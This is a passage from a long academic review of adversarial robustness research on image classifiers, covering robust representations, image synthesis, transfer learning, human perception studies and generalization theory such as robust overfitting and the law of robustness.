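Engstrom and colleagues used the same idea to examine a network's representation, the list of numbers R(x) in its second-to-last layer. They took two unrelated pictures, a source x₁ and a target x₂, and looked for a change to the source that would give it the target's representation:

$$\min_\delta \; \big\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\big\|_2$$

This is called inversion, and Ilyas and colleagues used it to filter their training set. If R records what is in a picture, the altered source should look like the target. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image usually still looked like the source, although its representation was nearly identical to the target's. With a robust ResNet-50, trained on Restricted ImageNet with an L2 limit of 3, the altered image resembled the target in its main features. This also worked for targets from classes the network had never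 trained on.

To test whether the robust network resists manipulation only near the source image, Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the picture could be altered. A small change to the pixels was enough for the ordinary network's representation to reach the target's. The robust network's came close only when the permitted change was much larger than the limit used in training. Even under tight limits, some visible features of the target appeared in the picture.

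In a related experiment, they picked one number in the representation and changed a picture to make that number as large as possible. With ordinary networks, this produced abstract patterns or something close to the starting picture. With robust networks, it produced recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs, and maximizing the same number produced the same feature from different starting pictures.

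Researchers had already obtained readable pictures from ordinary networks by adding constraints, such as random shifts during the search or a rule that favors natural-looking images. With these, it is hard to know whether a recognizable shape came from the network or the constraint. A robust network gives readable pictures without them, so the picture depends only on the network and the starting point. This is an advantage for people who want to inspect a network, though what they learn about the robust network may not hold for the ordinary one they would otherwise have used. The robust ResNet-50 is also less accurate than the ordinary one, at 92.4% against 98.0% on Restricted ImageNet and 57.9% against 76.1% on the full ImageNet.

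### Making pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. To make a picture of a given class, they drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to real pictures of that class. They then changed it by gradient descent to reduce the robust classifier's loss for the class, with an L2 limit of 40 on the change for ImageNet. The same method filled in missing patches, sharpened small images, turned horses into zebras and made rough sketches look like photographs, tasks that each normally called for a specialized network.

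Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of the generated pictures in two ways. The Inception Score uses another classifier, and is high when that classifier labels each picture confidently and finds many classes among them. On ImageNet the robust classifier scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator, although the two made pictures of different sizes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. On this measure the robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN, with 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score was high because their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so would make the classifier behind the score confident. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore the fairer measure.

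For this debate, the more interesting result is that Santurkar and colleagues' horse-versus-zebra classifier produced implausible pictures when they trained it with an L∞ limit on perturbations instead of an L2 limit. The classifier had apparently associated horses with blue sky. Blue sky is a robust feature because it covers many pixels and a small perturbation can't remove it, but it is a poor way to recognize a horse. Adversarial training removes features that are fragile in the chosen norm, but it can keep large, reliable pieces of background as well as parts of the object. Santurkar and colleagues expect harder datasets to make such shortcuts less useful.

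Image generation researchers applied the finding about gradients outside security. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses the gradients of a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model towards a class. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a low perturbation limit, which stays accurate enough to classify images as well as generate them.

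### Adversarial training or any kind of smoothing?

The linear example suggests that an attacker may not be essential. The attacker's only effect there was to penalize large weights, which a trainer could do directly. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez did something similar for neural networks by penalizing large input gradients during training. Tsipras and colleagues report that this also produced more readable gradients, and attacks on digit and character recognizers that looked like the target class. Goodfellow had earlier seen the same on MNIST with ordinarily trained RBF classifiers, which compare an input with stored reference points.

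Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It gets its robustness from averaging over random noise, without searching for the worst perturbation. Changing a picture to raise its score for a class under this method also produced features of that class. Readable gradients therefore don't depend on adversarial training, though they may depend on robustness of some kind.

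More robustness is not always better. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with the score, the direction of change that makes a picture more probable as a real picture. It tried three ways of making networks robust and varied the strength of each. In all three, the similarity between gradients and score rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On a small-image version of ImageNet, the most robust networks also lost accuracy.

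The paper's explanation is that the best networks are robust mainly "off-manifold", meaning to changes that lead away from realistic pictures. Their answers can still change when one realistic picture turns into another. A network that is too robust also starts to ignore the differences between real classes. Robustness within a norm ball covers both kinds of change equally, so it only approximates the property that produces readable gradients.

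The norm ball therefore deserves less credit for readable gradients. Such gradients need a network that responds smoothly to its input, and adversarial training is one of several ways to get one. But the alternatives are closely tied to the same research. Ross and Doshi-Velez also aimed at adversarial robustness, and Kaur and colleagues were following up on the images made by Santurkar and colleagues. Interest in small perturbations helped people notice and test the effect, even if bounding their size by ε was not necessary.

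### Better features for other tasks

Pictures that look right to researchers are weak evidence about representations. A more demanding test is whether the representation is useful for other tasks. Transfer learning adapts a network trained on a large dataset, such as ImageNet, to a new task with less data. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and ordinary networks as starting points for twelve image datasets. Previous work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, which should put robust networks at a disadvantage because their ImageNet accuracy is lower.

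They adapted the networks in two ways. In "fixed-feature" transfer, they froze the network and trained only a new final layer. In "full-network" transfer, they continued training every weight on the new data. The table gives accuracy for six of the twelve datasets.

| New dataset | Fixed-feature, ordinary | Fixed-feature, robust | Full-network, ordinary | Full-network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
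| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

With frozen features, the robust networks gained about 5.2 points on average across all twelve datasets, but more than half of the total gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. With full-network transfer, which usually gives better results, the average gain was about 0.75 points. Robust networks were also better starting points for finding and outlining objects in photographs.

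Salman and colleagues chose the best ε separately for each dataset, from a range that began at 0.01. A network trained at 0.01 is almost an ordinary network, so the best robust network was unlikely to do much worse than an ordinary one. The ties in the table are therefore not very informative, but the gains are, particularly since the team used separate training runs to choose ε and to measure the result.

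The best ε for transfer was 3 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller on most other datasets. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, an L2 change of 0.1 shifts each pixel value by about a fifteenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. A ResNet-50 trained at ε = 0.1 gets 74.8% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training and 62.8% at ε = 3. So for most tasks the useful amount of robustness was tiny, and training for strong robustness would have lost accuracy that the new task needed.

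They suspect that the difference comes from the level of detail in the images. Enlarging the tiny CIFAR images to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block, so the network can classify them using coarse features. A robust network ignores fine detail, which lowers its accuracy when two car models differ only in a headlight. To test this, they shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 and enlarged them again. The curves relating ε to accuracy then looked like those for CIFAR. This fits the explanation, but shrinking images is a crude way to remove detail, and they don't present the result as conclusive.

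The choice of norm seems to matter little for transfer. With networks trained under L∞ limits, a ResNet-50's frozen-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.2% to 93.7%. But not every added invariance helps as much. Networks trained on images with altered textures, to make them rely less on texture, transferred worse than robust networks on every dataset compared. It is still unclear whether training on random noise would work as well as training on worst-case perturbations.

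Salman and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier work by Ali Shafahi and colleagues had found that ordinary networks gave better clean accuracy on new tasks than robust ones. A concurrent study also found that robust networks do better, as Salman and colleagues did. Salman and colleagues call the reason robust networks transfer well an open problem, so the finding is useful but doesn't yet explain the networks' representations.

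### Perturbations that affect people

The claim that robust networks are more like people also needs tests on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, began with ordinary networks. Because they could not compute gradients through a brain, they made perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once and hoped that these would transfer to people. They also added a layer to the networks to imitate the blur of peripheral vision.

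In the experiment, 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen. Each session used one pair of classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. People could notice the perturbations, but the original class was still clear when they had time to look.

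Any added pattern might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognize, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps the perturbation's strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The table shows how many participants were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on each kind of comparison picture.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
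|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The flipped perturbation is the stricter comparison. If alignment made no difference, about half the participants in each row would do worse on the adversarial pictures, but between 63% and 72% did. Averaged over all trials, the difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The effect is probably real, but some individuals didn't show it.

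In another test, the picture showed neither of the two options, for example an airplane perturbed towards "dog" when the options were cat and dog. People in all three groups chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance. The bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people given more time resist these perturbations because signals travel back and forth between areas of the brain, while the networks only pass signals forward. A less reassuring explanation they offer is that people are vulnerable even with unlimited time, but to perturbations that can't be found using these networks. This work didn't need adversarial training, but it did need transferable attacks and, like the relabelling experiment, a limit on the size of the perturbations.

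Other researchers disagree about how much people and networks share. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably guess which label a machine gave to an adversarial image, even when the image looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to people making educated guesses from superficial features such as color and choosing from a short list of answers. It reports that agreement fell to near chance when these factors were controlled, based on five experiments that varied the images, the answer options and the attack.

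This criticism applies only partly to Elsayed and colleagues. They left out pictures with obvious color clues, such as dogs on large green lawns, and the flipped perturbations would have contained the same colors as the originals. But the test in which neither option was correct had no flipped control, so superficial resemblance could explain more of that result.

The perturbations in the 2018 experiment were visible. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, found that perturbations a viewer might dismiss as a flaw in the image can still bias people's choices. Attacks on machines made this finding about human perception possible by showing which faint patterns to try.

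### Robust networks as guides to human vision

The best evidence that robust networks in particular are useful comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), which used networks to design low-norm perturbations and asked people what they saw. Perturbations from robust networks strongly changed the category people reported, in the intended direction, while those from ordinary networks didn't. The paper calls these small changes "wormholes" because a short step in pixel space takes a person from one category to a very different one.

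The result depends on a norm in a way that the work on readable gradients doesn't. Anyone can change what a person sees by replacing the picture, so the discovery is that a small change is enough, and "small" needs a measure. The comparison with ordinary networks shows that robustness mattered, but not whether adversarial training was necessary or whether other kinds of smoothing would have worked too. The paper calls its estimates lower bounds because its networks are imperfect models of the brain and may miss some wormholes.

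Wormholes, however, cast doubt on the toy problem's assumption that a perturbed image keeps its original label. If a low-norm perturbation can make people see a different object, that label may be wrong at the larger values of ε.

Metamers offer another way to compare models with human vision. *MAME*, a paper on exploring metamers with human feedback, defines them as inputs that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light to a person. A researcher can make a model metamer by starting from noise and changing it until some layer of the network responds as it does to a real picture. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people, people should recognize the result.

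Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that people often can't recognize a network's metamers, which are pictures that the network represents in nearly the same way as a target picture. Mądry co-wrote both this paper and the one by Engstrom and colleagues, so the two don't come from rival camps. The pictures that Engstrom and colleagues made from ordinary networks are similar to metamers, and they looked nothing like their targets. Robust networks did much better in that experiment, but the researchers judged the pictures by eye, and it is harder to identify a picture without seeing the target.

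The two sets of results are compatible because adversarial training corrects only one kind of mismatch. It penalizes a network for responding to small changes that people ignore, but not for ignoring large changes that people would notice, which metamers reveal. A robust network can therefore predict well which small changes will alter what a person sees, as the wormhole experiments suggest, and still fail to distinguish two pictures that no person would confuse. A neuroscientist who wants a model of human vision would have to test for both kinds of mismatch.

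## What did the norm ball teach about generalization?

Adversarially trained networks still misclassified more than half of new CIFAR-10 images under attack, and researchers using the norm ball to study generalization had to explain why.

### Too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even under attack. On test pictures it scored about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack, so its poor robustness didn't come from an inability to fit attacked pictures. A large gap between training and test scores usually means that the learner has too little data, so they asked how much more data robustness requires.

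They worked out the answer for an artificial problem, the Gaussian model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a list of d numbers scattered around a center that depends on the label:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

The learner has to estimate θ from examples. Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. Each input number then has the same sign as the matching entry of yθ only 58% of the time. Even so, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. A classifier that computes w = yx from that example and labels new inputs by the sign of w·x is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the useful part of the score adds up to about 10,000 while the random part has a standard deviation of about 2,600.

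An attacker who can change every number by 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the sizes of the weights. Most of w is noise from the single example, so its weights are large, and the attack lowers the score by about 20,000, enough to make the classifier almost always wrong. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise, so the attack lowers the score by only about 7,500, and accuracy under attack rises to about 99.5%.

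Schmidt and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern. If σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy at any d. The number of examples n that a learner needs for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

for constants c and c′ and a fixed small ε. With far fewer examples, no learning algorithm does much better than a coin toss under attack. The proof needs only one perturbation per class, chosen without looking at the classifier, so a cleverer algorithm can't escape.

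The result depends on how the data are distributed. In a second artificial problem, every input number is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number back to +1 or −1 erases the perturbation and needs no extra data. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Defenses may therefore have looked impressive on MNIST because it was an easy test.

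### Training for too long

Engineers usually train an ordinary network until it has memorized its training set, and its test accuracy usually holds steady or improves. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, test error under attack fell sharply when they cut the size of the training updates after 100 passes through the data. It then rose for the rest of training, although error on the attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried.

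| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Lowest test error under attack | Test error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | L∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | L2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The finding was embarrassing for the literature on defenses. Ordinary adversarial training, stopped at its best point, had an error under attack of 43.2%. TRADES, a newer method that researchers regarded as a substantial advance, had reported 43.4% against the same attack. That figure also came from stopping early, since Rice and colleagues found that TRADES got worse too when they let it run to the end. They conclude that stopping early matches nearly all the gains from recent algorithms. (They chose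 the best point by looking at the test set, which flatters the result a little. A careful engineer would use a separate set of pictures.)

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training pictures. None worked better than stopping training early, except that adding unlabelled pictures sometimes produced a better network. Larger networks did better overall but overfitted too. The paper established the effect and a simple way to limit the damage, but did not explain it. The overfitting is consistent with a shortage of data, since a network with too few examples can reduce its training error by memorizing details that don't carry over to new pictures.

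### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

In the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

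Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the boundary between classes. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of about 41.5%. TRADES lets the trainer choose how much natural error to accept in exchange for less boundary error, but that doesn't mean the tradeoff is inherent in the images.

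Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether pictures of different classes lie within ε of each other, in which case no classifier could be right on both norm balls. In four datasets, they measured the L∞ distance from each picture to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest such distance between CIFAR-10 training pictures was 0.212, almost seven times the usual ε of 0.031. After they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest distance was at least three times the usual ε in every dataset.

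They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists when the classes are separated. If any two classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can give each input the label of the class with the closest member. An attacker who moves a picture by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. The proof doesn't apply to the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because its weak features come from overlapping normal distributions, which leave no gap between the classes.

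This shows that the benchmark pictures don't force a conflict between accuracy and robustness at the usual values of ε. Learning a classifier that has both is harder, because the one in the proof has to know every possible picture of each class, and nobody can build that from 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues blame the tradeoff seen in practice on current training methods, which either don't make networks smooth enough around the data or generalize poorly.

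Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how the conflict can arise from limited data alone. A simplified version of their example has two input numbers, and the right answer always equals the first. A learner who has no examples yet gives both numbers a weight of zero. If the first number has a variance of 1, the average squared error is 1. Now add an example with a correct answer: both inputs are 1 and the answer is 1. A learner that prefers small weights fits it by giving each number a weight of ½. If the second number has a variance of 10, the average squared error is now

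$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 10 = 2.75$$

In this example, adding a correct data point made the learner worse. Adversarial training adds many correct examples, all concentrated around the training images. The harm disappears when there is enough data to determine both weights. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less as the training set grew.

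Their remedy is robust self-training, which other researchers had introduced to raise robust accuracy. An ordinary network labels unlabelled pictures, 500,000 in this case, and a new network then trains adversarially on these and the original pictures together.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
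| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with the unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both accuracy and robustness, which a fixed tradeoff between them would not allow. But the robustly trained model was still 4.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model trained on the same images (91.8% against 96.4%), compared with a gap of 7.9 points without the extra images.

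### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can learn it

The argument from separated classes suggests that better training could eventually give both accuracy and robustness. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that this can fail even when a perfect robust classifier exists.

For a training set of 50,000 examples, each input in the construction has 23 numbers. Each of the first 22 is +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule, unknown to the learner, assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. The last number is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. Ordinary learning is trivial because the learner can read the label off that sign without error. A robust classifier also exists. It applies the rule to the first 22 numbers, whose signs no small change can flip.

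But an attacker can erase the last number, so a robust learner has to discover the rule. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, and if all rules are equally likely, the learner can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy can't exceed about 50.6%. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, robust learning takes about √d times as much data as standard learning, whereas here the amount of data needed grows exponentially with d.

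To test whether real pictures have anything in common with the random-rule construction, Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 principal components, directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. When they removed the first 512, leaving about 2% of the variation, an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. A small perturbation can wipe out differences that faint, so a robust network can't use them. When they kept only the first 16 components, with about 72% of the variation, an ordinary network fitted the training set almost perfectly but reached only 43% on test pictures.

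They then combined these 16 strong components with the faint ones and left out everything in between. An ordinary network scored 86%, while a robust one scored 35%. This is a better-defined version of Ilyas and colleagues' claim about non-robust features, because the faint components come from a standard calculation on the pictures, without a neural network.

They also measured the effect of more training data. Their networks are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the output never moves further than the input does, so it is possible to prove how large a perturbation each answer survives. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised the share of test pictures with a correct answer proven to survive any perturbation up to an L2 size of 36/255 by about 5 points. Extra computing power helped much less. One of their architectures reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% proven robust accuracy,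 depending on how they trained it. At 5 points per doubling, closing that gap would take about six doublings, or more than three million pictures, and the gains would probably shrink before then.

The evidence that data is the main obstacle is therefore fairly strong for small images. Schmidt's theorem, the way the conflict shrinks as data is added, and Prach and Lampert's experiments all support this conclusion, although the proven scores are only lower bounds on robust accuracy and come from one family of networks.

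### A price in parameters

A network can also be too small to be robust. Classical theory suggests that a model needs about as many parameters as data points to fit them all, but engineers routinely use far more. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting the data smoothly takes more parameters than just fitting it.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the steepest rate at which the output of f changes per unit of L2 distance. Take n data points with d input numbers each and a model with p parameters. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance σ², and the model fits the training data better than the noise should allow, with an average squared error of at most σ² − τ. Then with high probability

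$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

where the symbol Ω̃ hides constants and logarithms. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels. Leaving out the hidden factors and τ/σ, a model with 60,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. With 3 million parameters the minimum is about 4, and it falls to 1 only at about 47 million, which is n times d.

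The proof starts with one fixed function whose Lipschitz constant is L. It assumes the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input is almost always close to its average. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere have this property in high dimensions. The probability that the function matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most about N·exp(−nd/L²), and p parameters of reasonable size give a log N of about p. A good fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

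The bound is nearly the best possible, since a model that places a smooth bump on each data point fits all the data with about nd parameters. The limit on parameter size is also necessary, because a single enormous parameter could in principle encode every function needed.

The theorem is well established, and later papers have extended it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions with fewer assumptions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) recovers the original with different explicit constants before extending it. Its application to real networks is much less certain, and Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison highly speculative. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Both parameter counts are far below the predicted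 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that the images effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, which lowers the prediction to between 1 and 10 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

The law also doesn't imply that a model has adversarial examples. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, so a model could satisfy the law with a few steep spots far from any typical picture. Bubeck and Sellke note that the average squared slope can be tiny even when the model fits every point. They leave open how training error, smoothness and accuracy under attack on new data are related. The law does have one practical link to training, because it applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, and stopping early can prevent that. They cite the early stopping results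 of Rice and colleagues as support.

### Ordinary errors seen up close

All of these results treat robustness as an extra requirement that makes learning harder. A competing view is that adversarial examples are simply the ordinary errors of a classifier that lie nearest to a given input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a problem where the correct label is never in doubt. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere the point is on.

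After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones, so its error rate was probably not much above one in ten million. An adversarial search that moved only along the sphere, so that every point remained valid data and kept its true label, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

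High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be so rare and so close. Almost all of a sphere's surface in 500 dimensions lies within a short distance of any line that divides it in half, like an equator. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, then however its errors lie, the average distance to the nearest one is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. A classifier with 1% error has an error within about 0.10 of a typical point. Doubling that distance requires cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. At one error in ten million the limit is 0.23, so the measured 0.18 isn't far below the best that any classifier with that error rate could do. The argument rests on isoperimetry, as Bubeck and Sellke's does.

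A simpler network that squares its inputs can represent the exact boundary between the spheres, and with unlimited training data it learned a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. With a million training points, its error rate was again too low to measure, but its boundary was wrong in most directions and an attacker could find errors. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this dataset the only way to become much more robust is to make fewer errors.

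Real pictures fit this pattern less well. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 makes a network err more often on unmodified pictures while making its errors harder to reach. The theorem allows this because it only sets an upper limit for spheres, but clean test error can't fully explain how easy errors are to reach.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Nic Ford, Gilmer and colleagues studied errors on pictures with added Gaussian noise. Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat and lies at L2 distance r. Noise with standard deviation s in each pixel value then crosses it with probability Φ(−r/s). If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture at s = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.23 from the picture, while a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away. So a flat boundary is enough for an attacker to succeed with a change about a twentieth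 the size of the noise. Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors in noise are two signs of the same problem.

This explains why the nearest error is so close, but not why the network makes errors in noise. A network that relies on faint directions in the data, like those Prach and Lampert found, would make both kinds of error, so both accounts can be true. But the noise account weakens the case for studying the norm ball, because errors in noise are easier to measure.

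### Benefits for ordinary networks

If these results reveal something about learning in general, they should help people build better ordinary networks. The best-known attempt is AdvProp, from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* by Cihang Xie and colleagues (2020). It trains a network on both clean and attacked pictures but keeps separate normalization statistics for each, which are the running averages the network uses to rescale its internal numbers. At test time, the network uses only the statistics for clean pictures. Xie and colleagues reported higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. Attacked pictures can therefore help a network learn ordinary classification, provided that they don't distort how it handles clean ones.

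Robust self-training gives a weaker sign of the same thing. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, with a small ε, it gave better clean accuracy than ordinary training at every training set size they tried. Part of that gain presumably comes from the unlabelled pictures, which also helped ordinary training. They saw a clearer gain without the norm ball, when they used rotations and shifts instead. Training on the worst of ten such changes raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

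Most of the theory concerns robust generalization alone. Schmidt's bounds show how much extra data is needed to learn robustly, starting from a problem in which ordinary learning is already easy. Robust overfitting is more useful for studying ordinary networks because it supplies a contrast. Many theories try to explain why a network with far more parameters than data doesn't overfit badly, and a good one should also explain why the same network does overfit when trained on adversarial images. Rice and colleagues found that network size, a common explanation in the ordinary case, did not account for robust overfitting.

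Bubeck and Sellke make the broadest claim, offering their law as a partial explanation of why deep learning uses such large models. They also derive from it a bound on the difference between a model's training and test error. For a fixed collection of N functions with Lipschitz constant L, and n training examples with d input dimensions, one term of the bound scales as L√(log N/(nd)), so smooth functions of high-dimensional inputs generalize better than the size of the collection would suggest. But the result applies to functions that are already smooth. Ordinary training produces large networks that tiny input changes can fool, yet these networks often generalize very well, so their success on ordinary pictures must have some other explanation.

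## Do results inside the norm ball hold outside it?

By 2018 the field had nearly solved its toy problem, so researchers could test whether a solution would carry over to other problems, as hoped. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues then tested this network under different rules.

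Someone trying to get an embarrassing photograph of a victim past a social media site's filter can alter the picture as much as he likes, provided it still clearly shows the victim. The equivalent on MNIST is a picture that still clearly shows the original digit. One attack changed only background pixels, those more than two steps away from any bright pixel, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network or its training data, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

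Mądry and colleagues never claimed to resist changes like these, so the result doesn't refute their claims. Increasing ε can't solve the problem, because the altered pictures are so far from the originals in every Lp norm that a ball large enough to include them would also include other digits. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that further progress under the standard rules is unlikely to help against such an attacker.

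### Training for one norm

A fairer test uses changes that are small by a different measure. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness by one measure can rule out robustness by another. They used the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, in which an L∞ attacker can reverse the many weak features but barely move the strong one. They then added an attacker limited by the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

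An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1. The same budget applied to 10,000 weak features that each average 0.03 in the direction of the label only lowers their sum from about 300 to 298.

No classifier can resist both attackers. Suppose the L∞ attacker reverses the weak features of a +1 example, and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of a −1 example. In both cases, the strong feature now probably reads +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. The two kinds of altered example have exactly the same distribution, so whatever the classifier answers, it is right about one kind and wrong about the other. If R is the error rate under attack, then

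$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(f;\, L_\infty) + R(f;\, L_1)\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and a classifier that always gives the same answer does just as well.

They prove nearly the same result for L∞ changes paired with small rotations and shifts. If an attacker can move the strong feature to any of several places in the picture, a classifier must ignore all of those places to be safe. It then has to rely on the weak features, which an L∞ attacker can reverse.

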